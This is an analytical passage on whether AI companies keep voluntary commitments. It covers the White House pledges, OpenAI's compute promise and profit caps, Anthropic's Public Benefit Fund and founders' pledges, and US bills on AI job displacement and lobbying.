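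Regulators' attention helps companies keep voluntary promises, but regulators' threats do not. A manager who volunteers to escape a penalty has what she wanted once the regulator backs off, while one who volunteers without a threat probably had some other reason, which may last. Regular inspections make it harder for either to neglect the promise. DuPont is a partial exception. It backed limits on CFCs when it expected strict regulation, and it did stop making them, but by then a treaty was also forcing it to cut production.

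If the same pattern holds for AI companies, promises they make to forestall a law deserve less trust. For example, a pledge a company makes while Congress is debating whether to tax it would be less credible than the same pledge made unprompted. Even so, Short and Toffel argue that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

These results are associations, and regulators do not choose facilities to inspect at random. A heavily inspected plant might also be a large one with a full-time compliance department, which would help it keep its commitments whether or not an inspector came. Even if the finding about past records is not causal, it still helps an outsider predict whether a company will keep a promise.

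### The AI companies' promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. Four commitments concerned safety and security, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. The other four were meant to earn the public's trust, for instance by labelling AI-generated content and researching AI's risks to society.

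*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The team looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. The companies' average score was 53%.

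| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 signatories | 53% |
| Apple, which signed a year later | 13% |

These figures measure what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would score zero for it. That matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Wang and colleagues report the average score there as both 17% and 23%, because they give Palantir no credit in one part of the paper and full marks in another. But every security question was answered publicly by at least one company, so the others could presumably have said more.

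Companies promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments, which covered what models can do and where they fall short. A company that published nothing on this broke its promise, whereas silence on the other commitments means only that evidence is missing. The average score for this commitment was 64%.

Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received full marks because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step towards a vague promise. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

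One question, closely related to displacement, was whether the companies had kept their promise to support education and training that would help students and workers "prosper from the benefits of AI". Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI received the point, and Anthropic did not. A company needed only to show that it supported some such initiative, so the point does not measure how many workers it trained or whether any of them found a better job. Anthropic has published a lot about work since 2024, which these scores do not reflect.

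It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the earlier group's normal business was already closer to what the White House asked for. If so, the AI companies resemble the Business Roundtable's signatories, who said they were already doing what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within six months of making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

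### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a much more precise promise in the same month. It announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the next four years. Keeping this promise would mean giving up something valuable, because AI researchers need computing power more than anything else for their experiments, and OpenAI could otherwise use it to build and sell products.

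In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it anything close to 20%. Most of these people were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but their account fits what Leike wrote.

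The promise was less exact than it sounded. OpenAI did not say whether the team would receive its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The promise also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If that computing power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI published neither its total nor the team's share, so nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise.

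OpenAI still scored highest in Wang and colleagues' assessment, which covered the months of these events. The 20% pledge was not among the White House commitments it scored. A company can therefore do well on a list of 30 modest promises and still fall short on the promise that would have cost it the most.

### Which promises hold up

| Promise | Measurable? | Deadline? | Outside checks? | Penalty? | Result |
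|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety institute | Yes, through plant assessments | Continuing | Yes | Regulator could shut a plant | Lower risk of accidents, according to Rees |
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | No, members set their own targets | None | None | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
| Business Roundtable, 2019 | No | None | None | None | More violations than similar companies, but higher ESG scores |
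| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | None | None | None | Public evidence for about half |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 | Mostly | Four years | None | None | Reportedly far short when the team closed |

Outside checks backed by a penalty seem to matter most. The nuclear institute had both, and Short and Toffel's results for inspected facilities also suggest this. King lists impartial evaluation and pressure from government or campaigners among the common features of effective programmes. OpenAI's case suggests that a number and a deadline are not enough alone, since the company faced no penalty for missing them except embarrassment.

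A promise that includes a number makes failure easier to see. If OpenAI had promised only "substantial resources", Fortune would have had no story. Precise promises will therefore tend to look worse than vague ones in any list of broken promises, and a company that expects criticism either way has a reason to stay vague. Companies that name a figure deserve some credit for risking a visible failure.

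None of this proves that monitoring causes companies to keep their word. Nobody has assigned inspectors or penalties to companies at random, and the promises in the table differ in many other ways. Nuclear operators, for example, had their own reasons to fear an accident. There is stronger evidence that promises without checks or penalties achieve little, because the studies by King and Lenox and by Raghunandan and Rajgopal both had large comparison groups and data from before and after the promise. But they measured only emissions and violations, so companies may have improved in other ways.

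Promises to displaced workers would be harder to study than any of these. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law made both report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. No law makes employers or AI companies report how many jobs AI has replaced. If an AI company promised to help its customers retrain their staff instead of dismissing them, researchers could count the courses it paid for but not tell whether its customers had dismissed fewer people than other AI companies' customers had. The mandatory reporting that Anthropic has called for might supply some of the missing figures if it covered the employers who buy AI as well as the companies that sell it.

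## How binding are the AI companies' pledges of money and shares?

A promise of money or shares is easier to check than a promise of good behaviour, and a company can put it in a legally enforceable contract. In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a contract in *The Windfall Clause*, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous.

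O'Keefe and colleagues defined "enormous" profits relative to world output. In one of their examples, a company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion. A company with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe 1% of its profits between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, plus 20% of the remaining $800 billion, or about $171 billion in total. Today's AI companies earn far less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its profit is about $7 billion a year, and it would owe nothing until that profit had grown about sixteenfold.

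O'Keefe and colleagues saw this as a reason for companies to sign early. If a company's directors had thought in 2020 that it had a 1% chance of ever making $2 trillion a year, the clause would have had an expected cost of $1.7 billion a year, decades in the future, and the company would have gained goodwill immediately. The bargain gets worse for the company as large profits become more likely.

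No AI company is known to have signed the clause. Even if one did, it might book its profits in an affiliate that had not signed, or the other party to the contract might later agree to softer terms.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI once had a rule that worked like a windfall clause. The organization began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

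*The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI would raise its caps on investors' returns by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply them by about six over a decade. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

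Altman said that caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Investors also wanted the change, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on it.

Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for the total that the caps would have let investors and staff take before the nonprofit received anything. It leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares.

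| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $850 billion | Nothing | $221 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these figures, the nonprofit, and so the public, is better off with shares than under the cap as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. It is much worse off if OpenAI becomes worth several times that, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for and the one in which AI is most likely to have displaced a lot of people.

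OpenAI could not make this change alone, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities. They spent months negotiating over the plan. OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the company but gave that up in May 2025. The attorneys general then won further conditions, mainly about safety, but did not object to removing the caps, which had lasted only six years. Their supervision had some effect, but nobody in the negotiations represented workers who might lose their jobs.

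### What the OpenAI Foundation has to do

The OpenAI foundation's shares are the most binding of the large commitments. The foundation is a charity, so it must use its assets for charitable purposes, and an attorney general can sue if it doesn't. OpenAI's other shareholders have no right to take the shares back.

The law is much less specific about how quickly the foundation must spend the money or on whom. When OpenAI restructured, the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, including on jobs and the economy. That minimum is under 1% of the $130 billion. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion.

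By the end of 2025 the foundation had awarded $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits. It is also an anchor partner of RAISE US. Grants like these may help some displaced workers, but no worker is entitled to one, and the foundation could spend everything on medical research next year and still be acting as a charity. The foundation's independence is also limited, because almost all of its directors sat on the company's board when the new structure began.

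### The cash that Altman helped to pay out

Altman has already helped pay for a small experiment with something close to a basic income. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he started, ran the three-year experiment, which reportedly cost about $60 million, including $14 million from him and $10 million from OpenAI.

The researchers recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, most of them on low incomes. Starting in late 2020, a randomly chosen 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month to keep them answering surveys. If everyone received every payment, the total was about $40 million.

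Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that people who received $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work than people in the comparison group. They also worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. In a later version of the paper, the falls in income and participation were somewhat larger. Most of the extra time went into leisure, and the researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of people's jobs.

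Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more to friends and relatives. They reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these improvements had faded by the second.

The $12,000 a year still left most recipients a lot better off, since their earnings fell by only about an eighth of that amount. A smaller supply of labour would also matter less in an economy with too few jobs. But the experiment can't show how a basic income would work after mass displacement. Its participants could look for work in a recovering economy, they knew the payments would stop after three years, and $1,000 a month would replace only a small part of a paralegal's salary.

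The results the donors paid for were not especially good publicity for guaranteed incomes, but the researchers published them anyway. This is reasonable evidence that Altman wanted to know the answer. OpenResearch also kept its promise to make the payments, probably because it had a fixed sum to pay to particular people each month. But we can infer little from this about whether OpenAI would support payments that cost thousands of times as much.

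### The offer to the government

OpenAI's reported offer of up to 5% of its shares to the US government is far less settled. It may depend on other developers giving the same, and Altman has reportedly denied the plan in private.

The latest public accounts describe talks but no agreed terms. In late October, ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) found that the companies had still not decided how their plans for sharing wealth would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. OpenAI does not appear to have signed anything, so it can withdraw by ending the talks. If it did transfer the shares, Congress or the White House would decide how to use them, and could as easily choose to reduce the deficit as to help people who had lost their jobs.

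### Anthropic gives shares to a company it owns

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Eight days later it filed its S-1, the document a company must give the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Citing that filing, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into the fund. He does not mention the stockholders' vote, but his account suggests that Anthropic had done more than announce the gift.

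Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion, roughly 350 times what the company has set aside for research on AI and the economy. If the fund's shares were exactly 5% of the company before the sale, the roughly 1.4 billion new shares that Anthropic sold to the public and to its suppliers reduced that to about 4.6%.

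The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so issuing shares to it transfers nothing to outsiders. Anthropic gives something up only when the fund gives the shares to someone outside the company, or sells them and gives away the money. Likewise, under American accounting rules, a parent company's shares that belong to its own subsidiary do not count as outstanding in the group's combined accounts.

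So far, Anthropic has earmarked $70 billion but not given it away. It could presumably take the shares back by closing the fund or changing its purpose, unless the fund's rules prevent this. That would be embarrassing, but it would benefit the other shareholders, who would own nearly 5% more of the company.

Probably no one could go to court to stop the gift from being cancelled. Investors can sue over false statements in the documents that accompany a share sale, but only if they have lost money, and cancelling the gift would make them richer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, so a paralegal who lost her job to Claude could not.

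The fund also offers less protection than General Electric's pension trust gave in the Depression. If the fund sold some of its Anthropic shares and kept the cash, and Anthropic then failed, the company's creditors could try to claim that cash through its ownership of the fund. Money in a properly independent trust would normally be safe from them. Any unsold shares would be worthless in either case.

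### Who would decide

Anthropic owns the fund, so whoever controls Anthropic controls the fund. Lichtenberg explains that the fund holds Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as the shares on sale to the public but usually no vote. The founders therefore can't use the fund to get extra shareholder votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally turn into voting shares when an unaffiliated party acquires them, so an independent charity that received some could vote them.

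Those votes would have little influence. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects only three of the company's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four.

The best reason to think that Anthropic will not quietly take the shares back is that most of its directors were chosen by trustees who would gain nothing from a higher share price. Two of the four current trustees have relevant experience. Neil Shah is a former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. The other two are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

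But the trust is not a complete safeguard. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public. When loops wrote in early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees also choose their own successors, and none of them has to represent workers.

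No published rule directs the fund's money to displaced workers. Anthropic gives the labour market as one example of what the fund might address, and says the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations" or large donations to ordinary nonprofits. The only firm restriction bars the fund from using its shares for lobbying or political giving. The company promised to release more details about the fund's governance in the months after the announcement.

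If Anthropic decided to spend the whole fund on displaced workers and could sell every share at $83, it could make a one-time payment of $7,000 each to about 10 million people. That is roughly how many more people would be out of work if unemployment rose from 4% to 10%. The total is a substantial sum for a private company to give, but each payment would replace only a month or two of pay for most recipients. In practice, selling so many shares would also push the price down.

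### How fast the fund could grow

Anthropic says its board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% increase in value "above a set baseline". There are two ways to count these increases.

If Anthropic measures each 50% increase from the previous step, its value has to reach 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and about 5.06 times the baseline for the first four steps. If it measures every increase from the baseline, the steps come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on. The table assumes that the board adds the full 2% at every step.

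| Company's value | Fund's stake if increases compound | Fund's stake if all increases are measured from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the baseline | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 5.1 times | 13% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), a machine-written article, identified two readings of the pledge and noted that Anthropic had not specified the baseline. If a company worth $1 trillion grew fivefold, the fund would hold $550 billion on one reading and $1.05 trillion on the other.

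Anthropic's wording fits the second reading slightly better, because "above a set baseline" suggests a fixed starting point. But on that reading the fund would own the entire company once its value reached about 25 times the baseline, which the board can hardly have intended. With compounding, a 25-fold rise would take the fund only to 19%. Nothing Anthropic has published shows which reading is correct, so it would be wrong to report either 13% or 21% as the company's promise.

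The choice of baseline matters sooner. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was worth about $1.5 trillion at the November offer price. If the baseline is the May valuation, the company had already passed the first step when it went public, and the board could add 2%, worth about $30 billion. If the baseline is the value at the offer price, the company won't reach the first step until it is worth about $2.3 trillion.

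The escalator would cost Anthropic more than any other part of the announcement, but it is also the least binding part, because the board does not have to add anything. At each step, the directors can decide that the company needs its shares for something else. Like the Windfall Clause, the escalator would give the public a larger portion as the company becomes more successful, but a company that had signed the clause would owe the money.

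### The founders' fortunes and the research money

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. The seven pledges would come to about $112 billion, more than the fund, and each founder would keep roughly $4 billion.

The founders' pledges are personal, so the company can neither cancel nor enforce them. As reported, they have no deadline and no named recipients. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to give to charity, but usually at the request of a particular charity that relied on the promise or gave something in return. A promise to give to good causes in general doesn't give any one charity much of a case. A founder could also fulfill the pledge by funding vaccines or AI safety research, without giving anything to displaced workers.

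The founders could give the shares away without losing control. Lichtenberg calculates that they could part with 98% of their shares and still have a say over the special share. That removes one reason to delay, because a founder who had to give up control to keep the pledge might well break it. It also means that the pledge is evidence about how much they care about money, but not about whether they would let anyone else decide how Anthropic behaves.

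Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The Stochastic Parrot reports that this includes the founders' pledge and the shares the company gives to match its employees' donations. The fund accounts for about 5 percentage points and the founders for about 8, so around 7 must come from employees and the matching scheme. Describing the whole 20% as Anthropic's gift would be misleading, because much of it belongs to individuals who have each made their own promise.

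The smallest pledge is the $200 million that Anthropic announced in June for research on AI's economic effects. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in that much in a little over a day. Still, research grants are easier to enforce than most of the other pledges, because once Anthropic has signed an agreement with a university, it will usually have to pay the stated amount. The money goes to people who study displacement rather than to people displaced, which is reasonable if the research leads to better policy.

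### The pledges compared

Displaced workers have no legal claim under any of these commitments. The commitments differ mainly in how easily someone could undo them.

| Commitment | Who could undo it | Who decides on spending | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Nobody acting alone; charity law protects them | The foundation's board | $40.5 million in community grants by the end of 2025; later total unclear |
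| OpenAI's 5% offer | OpenAI | Not agreed | Nothing |
| Altman's and OpenAI's money for the cash study | Nobody, because it is complete | The researchers | About $40 million to participants, including other donors' money |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic, unless the fund's rules prevent it | Anthropic | Shares placed in the fund; no reported gifts to outsiders |
| Founders' 80% pledge | Each founder | Each founder | Unclear |
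| Anthropic's research money | Anthropic, until it signs grants | Anthropic | Unclear |

The ranking is a little unfair to Anthropic because its fund was only seven weeks old in early December, while OpenAI's nonprofit has existed for eleven years. A company can't spend $70 billion well in seven weeks, and a rushed programme might be worse than none.

The OpenAI Foundation owns its $130 billion in shares because OpenAI started as a charity and the attorneys general would not let the company discard it. When OpenAI's executives wanted to change the nonprofit's claims in 2025, the law obliged them to compensate it. The Foundation's stake is therefore more binding than Anthropic's fund, but it is weaker evidence of generosity.

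### Is flexibility a good excuse?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games". ABC News quotes him as saying that the company wanted public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment, particularly when some billionaires are belittling philanthropy, but found it too abstract to discuss. He advised Anthropic to fund effective nonprofits that already exist, and warned it against the arrogance of earlier technology magnates who assumed that success in business had made them good at philanthropy.

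Marcus is right about control. His complaint about disclosure was partly out of date within eight days, when the S-1 showed the number and class of the shares. But readers still can't tell from that disclosure what the fund is for or whether Anthropic can take the shares back, and these were always bigger uncertainties than the number of shares.

Anthropic says it chose a company over a charity to get "adjustability between different forms of giving". This is a serious argument, because nobody knows yet how many people AI will displace, or whether they will most need cash, training or something else. If Anthropic had tied the fund to retraining in 2026, it might have had to spend billions on courses that don't help, as the short courses at Armour's closing plants mostly didn't. American charities also generally have to show that the individuals they give money to are in need, so a charity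 might struggle to pay a laid-off paralegal who had savings and a working husband. A company can pay anyone it likes and also invest in businesses.

The same freedom lets a donor change course for worse reasons. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares and set up a limited liability company to do it. In 2025 their organisation stopped funding groups that worked on immigration and racial equity, and it later made biology its main business. Curing diseases is a good use of the money, and the couple had kept the right to change their minds, but the groups that had relied on them had no say.

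However, Anthropic could commit itself to helping people before it knows how best to do so. It could give the shares irrevocably to an independent trust for people who lose income because of AI, and let the trustees choose between cash, training and anything else that turned out to work. The trust would not have to be a charity, so it could pay people who were not poor. The trustees might make mistakes or sell the shares at a bad time, but Anthropic already lets outside trustees choose most of its board, which is a much bigger responsibility than deciding how to give away 5% of its shares.

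## Do the AI companies back their proposals in legislatures and elections?

Anthropic can support a bill by writing a letter, whereas giving away $70 billion requires lawyers, trustees and a plan. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills about AI since January 2025, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Some of them closely resemble what the AI companies say they want. Outsiders can check which of these the companies have supported and how they have spent their political money.

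### Two bills on reporting job losses

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all endorsed the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced in the US Senate in April. The bill would not require the companies to do anything. AI developers and their business customers could voluntarily send the Labor Department figures on how people use AI, broken down by task, place and age. The figures would have to be at least 91 days old and could not identify an employer, and the bill does not call for data on lay-offs. No federal agency could treat a company worse for not taking part. The department could go to court only if a participant had knowingly misrepresented its data.

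The bill would still do some good. If several developers reported in the same format, researchers could combine their figures. The department would also have to work on better public data about young workers in particular occupations. *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, quotes an endorsement from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a frequent critic of the industry, who called the bill "an important first step". But Anthropic already publishes figures of this kind, and the other companies could start now without a new law.

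Warner had introduced a stronger bill six months earlier with Josh Hawley, a Republican. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require every publicly traded company and federal agency to report each quarter how many people it had laid off substantially because AI had taken over their work, how many it had hired or was retraining because of AI, and how many vacancies it had left unfilled. For example, if Microsoft replaced 500 support staff with AI and decided not to fill another 200 posts, it would have to report both numbers to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of the quarter. The department would then publish a summary and the underlying data.

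This bill has weaknesses too. It sets no penalty for companies that fail to report, and employers would judge for themselves whether AI was a substantial reason for a lay-off. Companies that are not publicly traded would have to report only if the department wrote rules to include them. Law firms are mostly partnerships, so a paralegal who lost her job to AI might not appear in the figures. Anthropic would have to report on its own staff now that it is publicly traded, but OpenAI might not have to yet.

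None of the four companies is known to have taken a position on the Hawley–Warner bill. That is slightly awkward for Anthropic, because the sponsors cited Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs as a reason for introducing it, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*. By the following April, Senator Mark Warner's office was describing the problem more mildly. Its one-page summary, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, describes AI as "currently primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs".

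In June, Anthropic asked for mandatory reporting by AI developers. Reporting under the Warner–Budd bill is voluntary, and the Hawley–Warner bill covers employers, so Anthropic could reply that neither bill is the one it wants. But it could easily say this publicly and suggest an amendment.

A mandatory element isn't too controversial for Republicans either. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper that would encourage companies to share data on their use of AI but require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass lay-off. Three of the bill's five sponsors are Republicans.

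### Bills that would tax AI companies or take their shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take more from the companies than any other bill. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, which would give the government half of each company. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would control the fund's votes. The fund could not sell its shares or use its money to bail out AI companies.

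Sanders estimated that the fund would initially pay each person about $1,000 a year, or $340 billion a year for 340 million Americans. The bill would let the government spend 5% of the fund's value each year, so the fund would need shares worth at least $6.8 trillion. Since the fund could not sell any shares, the money would have to come from annual dividends equal to 5% of the companies' value. Technology companies usually pay a small fraction of that, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

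Public ownership has support well beyond Sanders. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Vice President JD Vance also indicated that the White House would support government shareholdings. In a June survey cited in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026), about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. The question was about half the stock, so the answers don't show how many people would have accepted a smaller share.

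No AI company is known to support the Sanders bill. Sanders wants the public to be able to block harmful developments, which goes further than anything Altman has proposed. The companies' reluctance is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company could want to share its wealth and still object to losing half its shares to a board of political appointees, especially when the promised payments depend on dividends it doesn't pay.

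A token levy is a fairer test, because it would cost much less and both Anthropic and OpenAI have raised the idea of taxing AI. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced one in August (Office of Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Large AI companies would initially pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever raised more, and the rates would rise as unemployment rose above 5% (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A company with $50 billion in annual AI revenue would pay at least $1.5 billion a year. The money would create jobs in construction, child care and elder care.

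Fortune asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed AI taxes or public ownership, and neither replied. Anthropic's silence is consistent with its framework, which leaves token levies for unemployment above historical peaks, while the bill would start charging at once. Still, a tax whose rate depends on unemployment is close to Anthropic's own way of thinking, and the company could have proposed a starting rate of zero. OpenAI has less of an excuse, because it suggested "taxes related to automated labor" without any condition about unemployment. By contrast, Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has said that his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax. (DuckDuckGo competes with Google, so he may have had more than one reason.)

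Senator Mark Kelly introduced a broader package in September. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reported that it would tax AI use, digital advertising and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Some of the money would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, and Gina Raimondo, the chief executive of RAISE US. Raimondo endorsed a tax on AI companies even though they support her organization, but the companies themselves are not known to have backed the bill.

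Anthropic and OpenAI also list a higher capital gains tax among their options. For years, Democrats have introduced bills to raise taxes on large capital gains, but neither company is known to have endorsed any of them.

### A bill that would cost them almost nothing

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act closely resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported that the bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance, cover more kinds of workers and let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%. Anthropic wants longer benefits to start automatically at about 10% unemployment, and OpenAI wants the safety net to expand without a new law. Neither company is known to have endorsed Wyden's bill.

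The companies would pay almost none of the bill's cost, so cost cannot explain this. Timing and politics are more likely reasons. Wyden introduced the bill eleven days before the midterm elections, with only Democrats as co-sponsors. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) also presented it alongside proposals for "fair contributions" from data centres, so a company that praised the benefits might have seemed to accept the charges. Or the companies may not care enough about unemployment insurance to put any political effort into it.

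| Bill | What an AI company would have to do | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act (Warner and Budd) | Nothing | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI endorse it |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley and Warner) | Report its own AI-related lay-offs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining every quarter, if covered | None known |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Nothing specific to AI companies | None known |
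| Token levy (Casar, Foushee and Jacobs) | Pay 2% on tokens or 3% on AI revenue, and more if unemployment rises | OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Fortune |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Pay taxes on AI use and excess profits | None known |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Hand over half its shares | No known support |

The only bill in the table with the companies' public support is voluntary.

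### What the companies lobby about

Companies must report every quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each subject, so outsiders can't calculate what share concerns displacement. The table gives total spending for the second quarter of 2026, taken from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. The subjects come from two Axios articles on filings from the first half of the year, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

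| Company | Spending, April to June | Subjects reported | Subjects about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Privacy, encryption, children's online safety, copyright, chips | AI workforce training |
| Google | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips | AI workforce training |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Tax, digital trade, patents, copyright, cloud computing | AI in education, loosely |
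| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards | None reported |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, infrastructure | None reported |

Journalists selected these issues, and a company may have raised others. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, may well have talked to senators about the Workforce Transparency Act. But if either had campaigned hard for unemployment insurance or a tax on AI, reporters who cover lobbying would probably have reported it, because it is newsworthy when a company asks to pay more tax.

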